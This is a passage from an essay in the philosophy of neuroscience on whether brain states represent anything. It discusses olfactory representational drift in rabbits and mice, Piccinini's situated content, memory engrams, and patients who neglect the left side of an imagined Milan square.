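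By this test, the invented reaching system contains only triggers. Its starting state leads to one fixed sequence of muscle activity, so the hand would end up in the wrong place if something pushed it aside. A motor cortex whose dynamics ran without input would be much the same. But if a monkey's brain can hold a state that specifies the target, and use feedback to produce whatever muscle activity gets the hand there, that state would pass the test. The dispute about whether input drives the motor cortex therefore bears on whether its activity represents anything. The experiments that pushed monkeys' arms are the right kind to settle this, but researchers would also have to find a state that stayed the same while the corrections varied, and show that altering it changed where the hand went.

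Ward acknowledges that it is hard to say what counts as a different behaviour. A motoneuron meets its muscle at several junctions, and the heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If these count as different ways of producing the outcome, almost every trigger becomes a representation. One reply is that scientists' purposes determine which differences matter, but then whether a state is a representation also depends on those purposes. Another is that two behaviours are different only if the system that receives the command treats them differently. Ward leaves open whether anyone can explain this without circularity.

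The outcome is similarly hard to identify. The premotor state leads to a grasp, which may lead to food, and different finger movements can produce both outcomes. Decoupling alone therefore doesn't determine whether the command is "grasp this" or "get food". Requiring a specific causal contribution helps if adjusting the state changes the grip without changing how much the monkey eats. Ward also allows replacing the causal contribution with a biological function, so that a state represents the outcome it has the function of bringing about. For a monkey reaching for a grape, that would raise the same question as the frog's signal, because both grasping and eating helped its ancestors to survive.

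## Odour responses that change with learning and time: situated content

Experiments on vision and movement usually rely on neurons responding in roughly the same way from one day to the next. A researcher who finds a cell that responds most to rightward motion can stimulate it the next morning. Responses in brain areas that process smell are often less stable. Critics of representation have taken this as evidence against the concept, and some defenders have used it to rethink where representational content comes from.

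### Freeman's rabbits

The olfactory bulb is the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. In the 1980s the neurophysiologist Walter Freeman placed a square grid of 64 electrodes on the surface of the bulb in rabbits. Thirsty rabbits learned that a certain odour came before a drink of water, and licked when they smelled it. Each time a rabbit inhaled, its bulb produced a burst of rapid oscillation. All the electrodes recorded much the same wave, but it was larger at some than at others, and Freeman mapped these differences with contour lines. After training, the contours showed which of the learned odours the rabbit had smelled.

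A rabbit's contours for sawdust changed after it had learned to recognise banana as well. The contours also changed when Freeman made a different odour the signal for water, although the same chemicals were reaching the nose.

Freeman and the philosopher Christine Skarda explained this with a dynamical model, in which the bulb's activity is irregular between breaths and settles into one of several stable patterns when the animal inhales a familiar odour. All the patterns depend on the same network of connections, so learning a new odour alters the old patterns too. They concluded that the patterns don't represent anything. In a 1986 essay, Skarda proposed replacing talk of representations with talk of neural processes that organise themselves and flexibly bring the animal and its surroundings to a certain end state. A critic replied in 1987 that most biologists could accept this as describing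 one important aspect of what cells do. The critic saw no need to give up "representation" as a metaphor for other aspects, and called Skarda's denial dogmatic.

The critic was right that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a pattern can have content without being permanent. In the Second World War, German operators changed the settings of their Enigma machines every day, so the same order produced different letters from one day to the next. The letters still stood for the order because the receiving operators changed their settings too. Whether Freeman's patterns likewise stand for odours depends on whether later parts of the brain adjust to the changes, which recordings from the bulb alone can't show.

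Freeman's results count against the simpler view that the pattern depends only on the chemical. Recordings from single cells in the piriform cortex, the main area that receives the bulb's signals, support him. Federman, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex*, trained mice in virtual reality to associate odours with visual scenes. After training, cells that responded to odours also responded to the mouse's position, the scene and the association between scene and odour, and their activity distinguished the odours better.

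### Responses that drift

Freeman's patterns changed when the rabbit learned something about an odour. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) found that responses in the piriform cortex of mice change even when nothing in particular happens to the animal. At any one time, the activity distinguishes odours well, but over weeks different cells come to respond to the same odour, a change neuroscientists call representational drift.

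In a 2020 preprint, Schoonover and colleagues used electrode probes cemented to the skulls of six mice to follow 379 units, signals that each seem to come from a single neuron, for 32 days. Every eighth day, each mouse smelled four or eight odours, seven times each. Responses on one day accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in responses eight days later, but for only 8 per cent after 32 days. Fewer than 3 per cent of the units kept stable responses throughout. A linear decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance by the last. Its accuracy when limited to the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff fell from 74 to 33 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

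About as many units responded to odours on the last day as on the first, so the cortex had not stopped responding. It is also unlikely that the electrodes had lost track of cells. In another test, five mice smelled some odours every day, which became familiar, and others only every eighth day. Each response can be drawn as an arrow in the cells' state space, where an angle of 90 degrees between two arrows means that the responses are unrelated. In the same cells and the same sessions, the arrows for the familiar odours turned by 0.4 degrees a day and those for the unfamiliar odours by 0.9. Losing track of cells should have affected both kinds of odour equally. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* raises the concern that changes in how much an animal runs, or how alert it is, can look like drift. The difference between the odours makes that explanation less likely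 here too. When daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar odours drifted as fast as responses to the others.

Schoonover and colleagues also paired an odour with a foot shock. The mice kept trying to escape from this odour throughout the experiment, even though the cortical response to it drifted as fast as the response to a neutral one. So either later areas kept adjusting to the changing response, or the mice recognised the odour by another route, as the olfactory bulb also sends signals to several other areas. Schoonover's group suggest that the piriform cortex may learn quickly and keep overwriting what it has learned, while a slower area stores what the animal needs to remember. Silencing the piriform cortex weeks after training would help to decide between these possibilities. If the mice still fled, they would not be relying on the drifting response at that point.

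### Whether the relations stay the same

The changes might matter less if the relations among responses stayed the same. Suppose we measure the responses of three cells to three odours, in spikes per sniff, and by day 30 the cells have swapped response patterns.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, day 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Pear, day 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Mint, day 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Banana, day 30 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
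| Pear, day 30 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Mint, day 30 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

A decoder that matches each new response to the most similar one from day 1 now gets every odour wrong, labelling banana as pear, pear as mint and mint as banana. But the distances between the responses are the same on both days, with banana and pear 2.8 spikes apart and banana and mint 11.3 apart. If a later brain area tracked the responses to banana and mint, it could identify the response to pear, because that response is always close to the one for banana. A defender of structural representation could then say that the vehicle is the set of relations between responses, which mirrors how similar the odours are, and that this vehicle has not changed.

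The evidence that real responses behave this way is mixed. Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities among responses also changed across days, gradually approaching those expected if the labels were shuffled. However, they had chosen odours that were very unlike one another. *Representational maps in the brain* describes a study with a larger set of odours, in which responses in the piriform cortex followed the chemical relations among the odours. Schaffer (2023), in *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*, argues that the relations among responses remain stable while the individual cells' responses drift.

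In the newest study, *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds amid adaptation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed images of mitral cells, which carry signals out of the bulb, in mice that smelled the same odours for seven to nine days. Responses to a pair of odours define a plane in the space of neural activity, and this plane rotated from day to day. A decoder that had to distinguish two nearly identical mixtures was right 71 per cent of the time when it was trained and tested on the same day. With six days between training and testing, its accuracy fell to 56 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent.

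Zheng and colleagues also examined responses to eight mixtures of the same two chemicals in different proportions. Along the main direction in which the responses varied, the mixtures largely kept their order from the first day to the ninth, even though the responses as a whole had moved. This supports the idea that some relations between responses survive drift, but the order gives much less information than the full set of distances between them. They acknowledge that they could not test the full set because they could observe only some of the cells.

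Their simulation suggests that the plane rotates because inhibition grows by different amounts in different parts of the bulb. Mitral cells excite inhibitory cells, which inhibit them in turn, and these connections strengthen with use. In the model, the plane rotated when the connections were mostly local, as they are in the bulb, but not when every inhibitory cell connected to every mitral cell.

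If the bulb's responses drift, it is less suitable as the stable source that Schoonover's group thought the rest of the brain might use. But *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses over up to six months, both in single mitral cells and in the population. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a response can change enough that a decoder fails to distinguish nearly identical mixtures and still count as stable by a broader measure. How much drift matters depends on how finely the animal has to discriminate between odours.

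### Piccinini: content built through interaction

Skarda wanted to replace representation with the interaction of an organism and its environment. In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) argues that representations come from this interaction. A nervous system moves a body, the senses detect what happened, and internal signals of reward and punishment indicate whether it was good for the animal. The nervous system uses this feedback to revise its connections. This builds what Piccinini calls a simulation, a set of inner states that change roughly as the body and its surroundings change. The nervous system uses the simulation to guide behaviour. A state's content is, roughly, the information it has the function of carrying about its target.

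This is a teleological theory of content, but it puts more weight on the animal's present dealings with the world than on its ancestry. Piccinini claims that it solves six problems. One is how a neural state can have content that doesn't depend on anyone's using it. The word "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish because Italian and Spanish speakers use it differently. Nobody inside the head uses neural states this way, so Piccinini says they get their content from evolution, development and learning instead.

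Piccinini's answer most relevant to drift explains how the brain matches its operations to the content of its states. A programmer can make sure that a computer infers "something is barking" from its symbol for a dog and not from its symbol for a cat, but the brain has no programmer. He argues that the same learning process creates a state and the operations that use it, so the two match from the start. Because learning never stops, later brain areas could in principle adjust as the set of cells that responds to an odour changes.

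This idea is promising but incomplete. Schoonover's mice smelled the test odours only every eighth day, and mostly nothing followed, so it isn't obvious what feedback a later area could have used to adjust when a new set of cells came to stand for the old odour. Schoonover and colleagues mention the possibility that the brain replays its activity while the animal rests and uses this to update the connections.

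Piccinini also argues that content has effects, because it is one of a neural state's causal powers. This is his answer to the objection that a neural state seems to move muscles through its physical properties alone, whatever it is about. He compares content to a truck's momentum, which results from the power of the engine and can push another car. Similarly, the content of a state representing that a dog is here results from the brain's power to track dogs, and is itself a power to guide the animal's response to them. This power depends on things outside the state, just as a key's power to open a door depends on the lock.

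The comparison with the key is only partly helpful. If an experimenter activated the same cells with no dog present, the animal would at first make the same movements, and the firing alone would explain each of them. The animal's history with dogs explains why the firing has those effects. This is Dretske's account of how content matters, and Piccinini's talk of powers doesn't clearly add to it.

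Piccinini declines to choose between "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's neural state. He thinks basic neural states need only be determinate enough for the animal's purposes, and that any of these labels will do if they pick out the same things where the frog lives. He leaves it to neuroscientists to find out what a group of cells responds to most under good conditions.

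He has a new argument that the content concerns things in the world and not patterns on the retina. As you walk past a flower, its image on your retina moves and changes shape, while the flower stays put. Your brain has to predict what you will see next and where to reach, and it does this better by tracking the flower. An opponent could reply that the brain is only tracking the collection of images that a flower can produce. But those images belong together only because a flower produces them, so the reply still depends on the flower.

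Piccinini says that an animal misrepresents a stimulus when it activates one representation although another available one would predict better. For example, an animal might see a horse on a dark night and activate the state it normally uses for cows. This state predicts that the thing will moo and will look more like a cow from nearby. The animal's state for horses would have made better predictions. Unlike Dretske, Piccinini doesn't have to say when learning ended and the content became fixed, which is an advantage if the brain never stops learning.

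On Piccinini's account, oddly, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet may not be misrepresenting it, because the frog may have no other state that would better predict the pellet's behaviour. A cleverer frog that had a state for pellets would be making a mistake. Piccinini could say, as other teleological theories do, that the simple frog's error is a failure of function, but then he would have to choose between "food" and "small dark moving thing" as the content of its state after all. His account also relies on structural representations, and Facchin doubts that anyone has observed these in the brain.

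### What an odour means to the animal

According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of his 2026 paper, the neuroscientist and geneticist Kevin Mitchell thinks neuroscientists should identify relations between the organism and its environment that are meaningful for the organism, such as being good or bad for its continued existence, rather than keep trying to match spikes with contents. They would then look for evidence of representation by asking how the animal behaves, what it has learned and how its behaviour evolved, which biologists know how to study.

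In an earlier essay that the blogger Downes quotes, Mitchell described an animal's subjective world as a map with the animal at its centre, showing only what it can sense and what matters to it. The map leaves out things that affect the animal's survival without its noticing them, such as carbon monoxide, which can kill a mouse but which a mouse can't smell.

From this starting point, neither Freeman's results in rabbits nor Schoonover's in mice are very surprising. The rabbits' patterns changed when the odour's consequences changed, as one might expect if the patterns reflected what the odour meant to a thirsty animal. For the mice, the odour paired with a shock remained threatening for weeks, so their relation to it stayed the same while the cells responding to it changed. A researcher who identified the odour's meaning with a particular set of spikes would have to say that the meaning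 kept changing or had disappeared.

Mitchell and Henry Potter have also argued that meaning plays a part in causation. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* illustrates this with an animal that learns to approach when it hears a tone, because the tone signals a reward. The experimenter then makes the tone signal punishment instead, and the animal learns to avoid it. The auditory cortex sends the same signal both times, but the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in evaluating outcomes, responds to it differently after the change.

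Krakauer and Ramsey could answer, as they usually do, that changed connections explain the avoidance. That seems right for any single trial. But an explanation of why the connections changed has to mention that the tone now came before something bad. Downes objects more generally that neuroscience needs aboutness no more than chemistry does. But an explanation of learning has to include something that does better or worse depending on what happens to it next, and chemists don't study molecules like that.

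Mitchell's approach is less helpful in explaining truth. A rabbit that runs from every rustle may live longer, even though there is usually no fox. To call the runs without a fox errors, we have to say that the rabbit's state was about a fox, not just that running was worthwhile. Starting from survival explains why foxes should matter to an animal, but we still need a theory such as Millikan's or Piccinini's to explain why the state has that content.

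### Latent structures and memory traces

Neither account identifies the vehicle when the active cells keep changing. According to Sprevak and Fallon, the philosopher Daniel Burnston and the neuroscientist Tomás Ryan argue in a 2026 paper that the debate has relied too much on the idea that single neurons encode information in their spikes. For them, to talk of neural representation is to commit to "latent structures" that govern how the whole organism behaves. These structures might take many physical forms, and for some of them it would hardly matter what any one neuron responds to.

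A 2015 memory experiment by Ryan and colleagues, from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, shows what such a structure could be. They gave mice electric shocks in a particular cage. Cells in part of the hippocampus that were active at the time went on to make a protein that let the researchers switch them on with light. Straight after the training, some mice received a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, which normally prevents a lasting memory from forming. When these mice returned to the cage the next day, they froze much less than untreated mice, as if they had forgotten the shocks. But the drug-treated mice did freeze in a different, harmless cage when the researchers used light to switch on the cells that had been active during the training.

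The drugged mice kept some trace of what they had learned, although the original cage could no longer activate it. Their labelled cells lacked the stronger synapses that usually follow learning but were still preferentially connected to labelled cells in other areas. Ryan's group proposed that the memory lay in this pattern of connections. Someone who only recorded spikes while a mouse sat in the original cage would have had no reason to suspect it was there. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an inactive structure can preserve what an animal has learned. It gives weaker evidence about content, because freezing shows that the mouse was afraid but doesn't show that it remembered that cage.

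Memory researchers call such a lasting trace an engram. Whether it is a representation is partly a matter of terminology. In *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, Rugg and Renoult note that their colleagues use "representation" both for the dormant trace and for the activity that occurs when someone remembers, but reserve it themselves for the activity. In their view, a trace exists when an event has changed the brain in a way that encodes information that can later be reactivated. They count the later activity as remembering only if it would not have occurred without the event, so someone who vividly "remembers" a party that never happened is imagining it.

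Rugg and Renoult's account allows a memory's vehicle to form long after the event that is its content. Remembering an event can lay down a new trace, so a memory of a childhood birthday may depend on changes that occurred in the brain last week. They say that activity during remembering correlates with the original activity, rather than resembling it, because different cells might carry the same content. Drift would then not prevent remembering, as long as a chain of causes connected each set of cells to the event.

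### Which part is the vehicle

The experiment with light leaves open exactly what the researchers activated. They switched on whole cells, but the memory could depend on the cells as a group, on the synapses between them or on molecules inside them, and neuroscientists have proposed all of these. Mace argues in a 2026 paper that the difficulty is not only a lack of data.

Part of the problem is deciding where a vehicle begins and ends. If a group of cells gains or loses a few members, researchers could say that they have a better estimate of the same vehicle, or that it is a different vehicle. In practice the boundary often depends on the equipment, for example on which cells a labelling method happened to catch. Mace calls this vehicle indefinity. The other part, vehicle disjunctivism, is the problem of choosing among several candidates. This is hard because an intervention on the brain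 changes many things at once. Light that activates a cell also affects its synapses and chemistry, and nobody can hold the rest constant to see which mattered.

Scientists usually settle such questions by finding the same thing again with other methods, in other animals and other laboratories. Mace thinks this strategy fails here because researchers must know what to look for before they can find it again. They can get around this by using a coarser description, such as the percentage of cells in an area that were active. That percentage is easy to find again, but it doesn't show which cells, synapses or molecules were responsible. Mace concludes that we have good reason to be pragmatists about vehicles and to let the purposes of the research help decide what counts as one.

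If the vehicle for an odour is a set of cells, drift gives the mouse a different one every few weeks. If it is a set of relations among responses, the mouse may have kept the same one, but the evidence is divided on whether those relations last. The proportion of cells that responded stayed nearly constant for 32 days in Schoonover's mice, but that measure is too coarse to distinguish one odour from another.

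This indeterminacy is awkward for deflationists such as Egan, who treat vehicles as real and only the content as a matter of convenience. It is less clearly a problem for realists. Biologists bred plants and animals on the assumption that something passed traits from parent to offspring, long before they knew whether it was protein or DNA, and they were right. Mace describes the indeterminacy as a limit on what we know, so it doesn't show that brains have no vehicles, only that realists can't yet point to one.

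A reader of Mace's summary asked what the word "representation" adds if neuroscientists identify vehicles entirely by what causes them and what they do. Mace agreed that the causal organisation provides much of the explanation, and suggested that talk of representation lets researchers connect that organisation to things outside the animal. For the mice that kept fleeing from an odour, the connection is easy to state, since the odour had once been paired with a shock. It is harder to find what in the mouse preserved that connection while its piriform responses changed. Schoonover's electrodes were all in the piriform cortex, so they couldn't have detected it anywhere else.

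## Patients who neglect half of an imagined square: mental representation in psychology

Schoonover's mice could show what they remembered about an odour only by trying to escape from it. People can say what they remember, so psychologists can study memory and imagination without recording from neurons. Some striking evidence comes from patients with neglect, a disorder in which damage to the right side of the brain makes people ignore things on their left. Such a patient may not notice the food on the left half of a plate.

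### Describing a square from both ends

Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978), in *Unilateral neglect of representational space*, tested whether neglect also affects remembered scenes. As Psychiatric Times' *Mental Representations and Unilateral Neglect* explains, both patients knew the Piazza del Duomo in Milan. When they imagined facing the cathedral from across the square, they named things on the right but omitted most of those on the left. They then imagined standing at the cathedral and looking back across the square. According to *Visuospatial Neglect*, a 2019 review, they again described the right-hand side, which now included the features they had omitted before.

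Whether the patients mentioned a building depended on whether it would be on their left or right from where they imagined standing. They therefore hadn't forgotten the buildings on either side of the square. A fault in their eyes can't explain the omissions, because they weren't looking at the square.

The experiment doesn't show whether the patients formed an image without a left half or formed a complete image and attended only to the right of it. Bisiach, Capitani and colleagues (1981), in *Brain and conscious representation of outside reality*, favoured the explanation that the spatial framework of the image is damaged, and criticised the idea that patients fail to scan part of it. A 2020 study, *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect*, found that patients' descriptions became less lopsided after researchers stimulated their balance organs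 by running water into the ear. This suggests that patients can still imagine some of the left side, but the stimulation might help them either to form the image or to explore it.

### Later patients and exceptions

Two patients can't show how common the disorder is. Guariglia, Palermo and colleagues (2013), in *Neglecting the Left Side of a City Square*, tested 96 people with damage to the right hemisphere, on average about a year after it occurred. Each described two familiar squares from opposite ends. If L and R are the numbers of things someone named on the left and right, their score was

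100 × (L − R) / (L + R)

A person who named four things on the left and six on the right would score −20. Guariglia's group counted a score of −20 or lower as neglect, because none of the 30 healthy people they tested scored below about −15.

The patients also compared imagined clocks. They heard two times, such as 3:00 and 5:30, and said which one would put the hands at a wider angle. The hands were on the right of the clock face for half the questions and on the left for the other half. The patients also took four other tests, such as crossing out lines on a sheet of paper, to check for neglect of things they could see.

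| | Neglect in imagination | No neglect in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of things in view | 20 patients | 16 patients |
| No neglect of things in view | 14 patients | 46 patients |

The two kinds of neglect often occurred together. Neglect in imagination affected 20 of the 36 patients who neglected things in view, but only 14 of the other 60. Each kind also occurred alone, with 16 patients neglecting only things in view and 14 neglecting only things they imagined. Some of those 14 may once have had both kinds and recovered from neglect of things in view. But they weren't borderline cases, because the study excluded anyone who had failed just one of the four tests of neglect for things in view.

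Of the 34 patients with neglect in imagination, 24 showed it only for city squares, three only for clocks and seven for both. Guariglia and colleagues conclude that the brain has partly separate systems for imagining places people can move through and objects they can't. Earlier single cases fit this conclusion. One patient could not imagine the left side of landscapes or maps but had no trouble imagining the inside of her car. Another did badly with the left side of imagined clocks but described a city square normally.

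However, the difference between 24 and three probably exaggerates the separation. A patient who named nothing on the left of a square would score −100. A patient who could imagine nothing on the left of a clock could still get about eight of the 16 left-hand questions right by guessing and, with all 16 right-hand questions correct, would score only −33. Because the cut-off was −20 for both tests, the clock test was more likely to miss a milder problem. This difference in scoring doesn't explain the patients who failed only the clock test.

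Neglect in imagination also follows damage to different parts of the brain. *Visuospatial Neglect* lists patients who had only this form of neglect, with damage in the frontal lobe, the thalamus or the parietal lobe. *In search of the disappeared half of it*, a review of 35 years of research, concluded that the disorder's relation to behaviour and anatomy was still unclear.

### The argument from absent things

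The patients were describing a square that was not in front of them. Planning a journey and remembering a party also involve thinking about something that isn't currently affecting the senses. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio called problems that require such thinking "representation-hungry".

Clark and Toribio argue that successful behaviour requires information about its target. If the target isn't providing any, something inside the person or animal seems to have to stand in for it. Facchin quotes their example of macaques in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*. A high-ranking female tends to support monkeys that groom her, so other monkeys avoid fighting those they have seen grooming her. They continue to avoid them long after the grooming has stopped, so they seem to need some record of it. Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had provided an explanation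 without representations, not that one was inconceivable.

Facchin answers that the argument wrongly assumes that information about a target is absent whenever the target is. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan and wants to see the cathedral. She has never been to the city and has no inner map of it, but she finds the cathedral by following signs, consulting metro maps and asking people. Facchin argues that the cathedral's being out of sight is no reason to think Benedetta's brain contains representations, though he doesn't claim that it contains none.

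This is a good answer for much of everyday life, but it doesn't help with the patients, who were describing the same cathedral's square from memory, without anything like Benedetta's signs to tell them what stood on each side. Facchin treats tasks done entirely in the head, such as dreaming, as exceptions his argument doesn't need to cover. That is reasonable because he is only trying to show that the challenge doesn't arise in general. But anyone who thinks that no cognition involves representations still has to explain the exceptions.

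Something in the patients must have preserved the layout of the square, or they could not have named the right buildings from each end. A rat's replay of a route suggests something similar, but the patients could also tell the experimenters what they were imagining. The argument from absence doesn't show whether what preserved the layout has content, and philosophers who reject inner content have an explanation of imagination that doesn't rely on it.

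### Imagining as a way of perceiving again

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, imagine a woman who has to walk around a sideboard in her hallway every day. Someone removes the sideboard, but she doesn't notice in the dark and takes the same curved path. If she didn't need to represent the sideboard while it was there, its removal can't mean that she represents it now, because she is doing what she did before.

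Degenaar and Myin apply this reasoning to mental images. Suppose that seeing is a way of interacting with one's surroundings, in which moving the eyes and head changes what reaches the senses in familiar ways. Imagining could then be a partial repetition of that activity without the object. As evidence that the two are related, they point out that seeing and imagining involve many of the same brain areas. People also make some of the same eye movements when they imagine an object as when they look at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. If perceiving does not involve an inner description of the world, imagining need not involve one either. They claim only that the absence of an object gives no additional reason to believe in representations, and do not try to prove here that perceiving works without them.

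Their account explains the original experiment well. A person with neglect who stood in the square would overlook the buildings on the left, and the opposite ones when looking back from the other end. If imagining the square repeats the activity of looking at it, patients should make the same omissions when they imagine it. Their two descriptions might then draw on two sets of habits, one for each end of the square, with no inner map connecting them.

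The 14 patients who neglected only what they imagined are harder to explain. They could explore the left side of what was in front of them, so they had not lost that activity altogether. Degenaar and Myin could say that these patients had trouble starting it without an object to prompt them, but their account would then need a separate starting process that damage can affect on one side of space only. These patients are just as much a problem for the view that imagining reactivates the representations used in seeing. *Visuospatial Neglect* takes such patients as evidence against the view that seeing and imagining depend on the same parts of the brain.

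An experiment by Robert Logie and colleagues, described by Guariglia and colleagues, better tests whether imagining only repeats earlier looking. Two patients with neglect in imagination saw an arrangement of four objects. After the experimenters removed it, the patients described it either as they had seen it or as it would look from the opposite side. In both cases, they failed to report objects on the left of the imagined scene. When they imagined the opposite view, they could report the objects that had originally been on their left, because these were now on the right.

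The patients had not seen the objects from the opposite side, so they had no earlier act of looking from there to repeat. Degenaar and Myin's account allows for new views, since they say that someone who imagines a scene is in the condition they would be in if they were seeing it. People also learn how the look of things changes as they walk around them, and this general skill might help, but it doesn't include knowledge of which object was next to which in this arrangement. The patients must have kept that information after the objects had gone, in a form they could use to work out a view they had never had.

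Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, would call what the patient kept a mental model. On this view, a model represents something if its user can draw useful conclusions about that thing from the model, as an engineer can from a scale model of a bridge. Pesonen puts usefulness for a purpose before truth, but the purpose in this task is to say correctly where the objects were, so a useful model must also be accurate.

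Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who also deny that the frog's signal has content, could accept that the patient keeps information about the square's layout but deny that the state carrying it is true or false. On their view, the patient's spoken description can be wrong even if none of the states that precede it can be. The omissions don't refute this view, because a patient who leaves out a building hasn't said that it isn't there, just as a map torn in half isn't wrong about the missing streets.

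Mistakes about position would be better evidence. Suppose someone describes the square from both ends and each time puts the same café next to the wrong building. The obvious explanation is that they remember the layout wrongly. If they misplace the café only when they imagine the less familiar view, they probably remember the layout correctly and made a mistake in working out the view. To distinguish these cases, a psychologist has to assess the accuracy of the remembered layout as well as that of the final description. An opponent could say that the remembered layout merely fails to match the square. But if this mismatch explains why the person's descriptions are false, it explains much of what defenders of representation use inaccurate content to explain.

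### Aizawa's inference from behaviour

This reasoning starts from what people say and infers a state that nobody has observed. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner rejected such explanations. He complained that psychologists attribute to a speaker exactly the ideas that would produce the words they want to explain. "We evidently construct the ideas at will from the behavior to be explained," he wrote.

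Aizawa defends such inferences in *The Evidence for Representations*. He calls them abductive, meaning that one accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence. He argues that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used abduction in their Nobel Prize-winning research on nerve impulses, so psychologists should not reject it just because its conclusions are about things they can't observe. Their example doesn't show that every abductive inference is sound, and Aizawa says philosophers still have to work out the limits of abduction.

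According to Sprevak and Fallon, Aizawa thinks that Pohl and colleagues overlook this source of evidence. More than twenty years before anyone reported place cells, Tolman inferred that rats had cognitive maps. His hypothesis may have needed more support, but he had some reason to propose it without neural recordings.

Skinner's complaint would be fair if the patients had described the square only once. Saying that they left out the buildings on the left because their image had no left half would just restate the omission as a fact about an image. But in the second description they left out the other buildings instead, as they should have if the trouble was with the left side of whatever they imagined. If they had forgotten the first buildings, they should have left out the same ones again. The hypothesis made a prediction that could have failed, so the psychologists were not free to invent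 whatever inner state they liked.

But the same results fit both an incomplete image and a failure to attend to part of a complete one. Aizawa distinguishes abduction from a theory of how to choose between rival explanations, and choosing between these two requires further experiments. Krakauer and Ramsey object that the inner state might be only a causal mediator, and the inference doesn't rule this out. Logie's experiment makes it harder to describe the state as a simple relay, because the patients could use what they had retained to describe the objects from a new direction.

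Aizawa also admits that nobody has explained how to combine evidence from behaviour with evidence from single cells. Place cells seem to support Tolman, but showing that their activity is the map he had inferred requires a further argument.

### Krakauer on mental and neural representation

Krakauer, a stroke neurologist, doubts that neuroscientists who report neural representations are studying what psychologists infer from behaviour. In a discussion with Middlebrooks after his commentary on Favela and Machery's survey, he said that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations exist, by which he means the abilities people use to think about things, plan and imagine. He argues that disease can selectively destroy these abilities, and that this is why people are so afraid of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

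Neglect in imagination fits this description unusually well. The patients still knew the square and could talk about it, but could not imagine one side of it. Some could still imagine both sides of a clock.

According to Krakauer, neuroscientists since Hubel and Wiesel have borrowed the word "representation" for something else, the information that neural activity carries about a stimulus. He points out that physiologists rarely say that the sensors behind the stretch reflex, which makes a muscle contract when stretched, "represent" the muscle's length. Yet when researchers find the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, an area associated with thinking, they readily say that neurons represent things. Krakauer thinks that the cognitive task influences their wording and that the shared word then makes the correlation look like the beginning of an explanation of thought. He doesn't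 expect maps in the brain to explain thought either.

Egan made a related suggestion that neuroscientists who say "represents" mean only a causal or informational relation. Machery replied that neuroscientists do distinguish "represents" from causal or informational terms, since those in the survey readily said that brain activity responds to a face but hesitated to say that it represents one. Krakauer answered that people draw this distinction when a questionnaire prompts them to, but not in their everyday work.

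The survey supports Machery on the narrow point that the words are not interchangeable. It doesn't show that neuroscientists distinguish neural representations from mental ones, because it had no questions about that. Machery suggested testing part of Krakauer's claim by searching published papers to see whether the word becomes more common as the research moves from the spinal cord to areas involved in thinking.

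Cao would let neuroscientists keep the word, and thinks it does harm only when someone treats the two notions as one, for example when philosophers read that neurons represent things and conclude that science has confirmed their theories of thought. It would be a similar mistake to argue that because some parietal neurons respond to places on the left, their loss explains why a patient can't imagine the left side of a square. Their loss might explain it, but one would have to show how the patient uses those neurons to imagine the square. Krakauer makes a similar point about language. He knows where a stroke has to occur to disrupt speech, but says he learns little from this about how the brain produces speech.

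Machery also objects that Krakauer ties representation too closely to what people are aware of. Psychologists explain reading partly by unconscious steps that turn letters into sounds, and they describe these steps as operating on representations. Krakauer says he accepts unconscious representations, but elsewhere in the discussion he describes representation as a conscious moment of use. On that description, a memory that nobody is recalling is only stored information that could become a representation. Cao counts such a memory as a representation if it is stored in a form that the person can regularly retrieve. Machery adds that a map of Paris buried in a garden is still a map of Paris, even though nobody is using it.

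When the patients first described the square, they left out buildings that they could name a little later when they imagined it from the other end. Krakauer would say that they had information about these buildings but were not representing them. This emphasizes that the patients had lost the use of the information from one point of view. But Machery's comparison explains mistakes better. If someone has misremembered for years which side of a square a café is on, it seems natural to say that the memory was wrong all along, even when nobody was asking about it.
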